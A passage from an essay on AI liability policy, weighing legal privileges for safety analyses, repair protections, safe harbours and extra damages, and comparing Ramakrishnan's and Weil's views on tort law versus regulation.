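Some laws encourage reporting by limiting how others can use the report. If American pilots report their own unintentional mistakes to NASA within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not penalise them. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A 2005 federal law lets hospitals share their analysis of medical errors with safety organisations without having to give it to patients' lawyers, although patients can still get their own medical records.

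A similar rule for AI could protect engineers' analysis of a test and still give the clinic the logs showing what the agent did. In the example, a strictly liable developer would run the test if the results were kept out of court. Victims would find it harder to prove causation, but there would be less than half as much harm. The protection should not extend to a developer that finds a serious danger and does nothing, because companies could then hide their worst documents by calling them safety research.

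Repairs also need legal protection. Galasso and Luo note that lawyers advise device makers to think carefully before redesigning a product during litigation, because claimants may use the new design to argue that the old one was defective. Federal courts do not allow this, but California's highest court ruled in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's similar rule does not apply to strict product liability. A developer in California might worry that patching its agent after the first break-in would help the clinic's case, though leaving the flaw in place would usually be far riskier.

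A safe harbour reduces liability for companies that meet a safety standard. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that this can be worthwhile when courts' mistakes make lawsuits unpredictable and discourage activities that benefit the public. Compliance should block lawsuits altogether in some cases and only reduce the penalty in others. The US Supreme Court took the first approach in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) for medical devices that pass the FDA's strictest review, and the number of lawsuits over those devices fell.

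No existing review of AI could justify the same protection, and Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would accept safety protocols that developers write themselves. A more defensible safe harbour would protect a developer only from punitive damages, and only if independent evaluators had tested the model and the developer had disclosed the results to a regulator. Victims would still receive compensation. Under strict liability, the developer would also still have a reason to do more than the standard required.

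Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that injured someone should pay extra damages if it had not discovered and disclosed the incident, or had not hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for the same failure. In the example, raising damages by a little over 40% for developers that skipped the test would make a strictly liable developer run it, even if victims could use the results in court.

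### Whether liability should be at the centre

Even with such penalties, Ramakrishnan concludes that relying on liability alone would be "in certain respects perverse". It could discourage developers from investigating the dangers that society most needs to understand. A developer that expects a judgment to bankrupt it also has little to lose, so it might rush out a more dangerous model in the hope of earning enough to survive. He therefore wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks, with officials or independent experts checking their work before anyone gets hurt.

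In September 2024 he argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, because detailed rules might be premature while highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He has since changed his mind and now thinks those capabilities are appearing.

Weil published his case for putting liability at the centre a month before that article, in reply to an earlier one by Ramakrishnan, Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung. He argues that regulators have to write rules before anything has gone wrong, so they will make some too strict and others too weak, while a jury can see how a particular system failed. He adds that developers who expect to pay for accidents would probably follow the clearly worthwhile rules even if regulators didn't impose them.

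The testing example is an exception to that last claim. The test prevents three dollars of harm for every dollar it costs, but a strictly liable developer skips it because victims can trace only 40% of the harm without the results. If victims could trace all of the harm, the developer would run the test. Weil expects AI harms to be mostly traceable, but whether victims can trace them depends largely on the logs and test records that developers choose to keep.

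A legal duty to test models, keep logs and report incidents would make Weil's proposal work better. He already accepts some direct regulation of published model weights and of security against hackers working for foreign governments. Weil and Ramakrishnan would still disagree about who should judge a model's safety before release. Ramakrishnan would give much of that job to officials or independent experts, while Weil would rather require developers to find an insurer willing to cover the risk.
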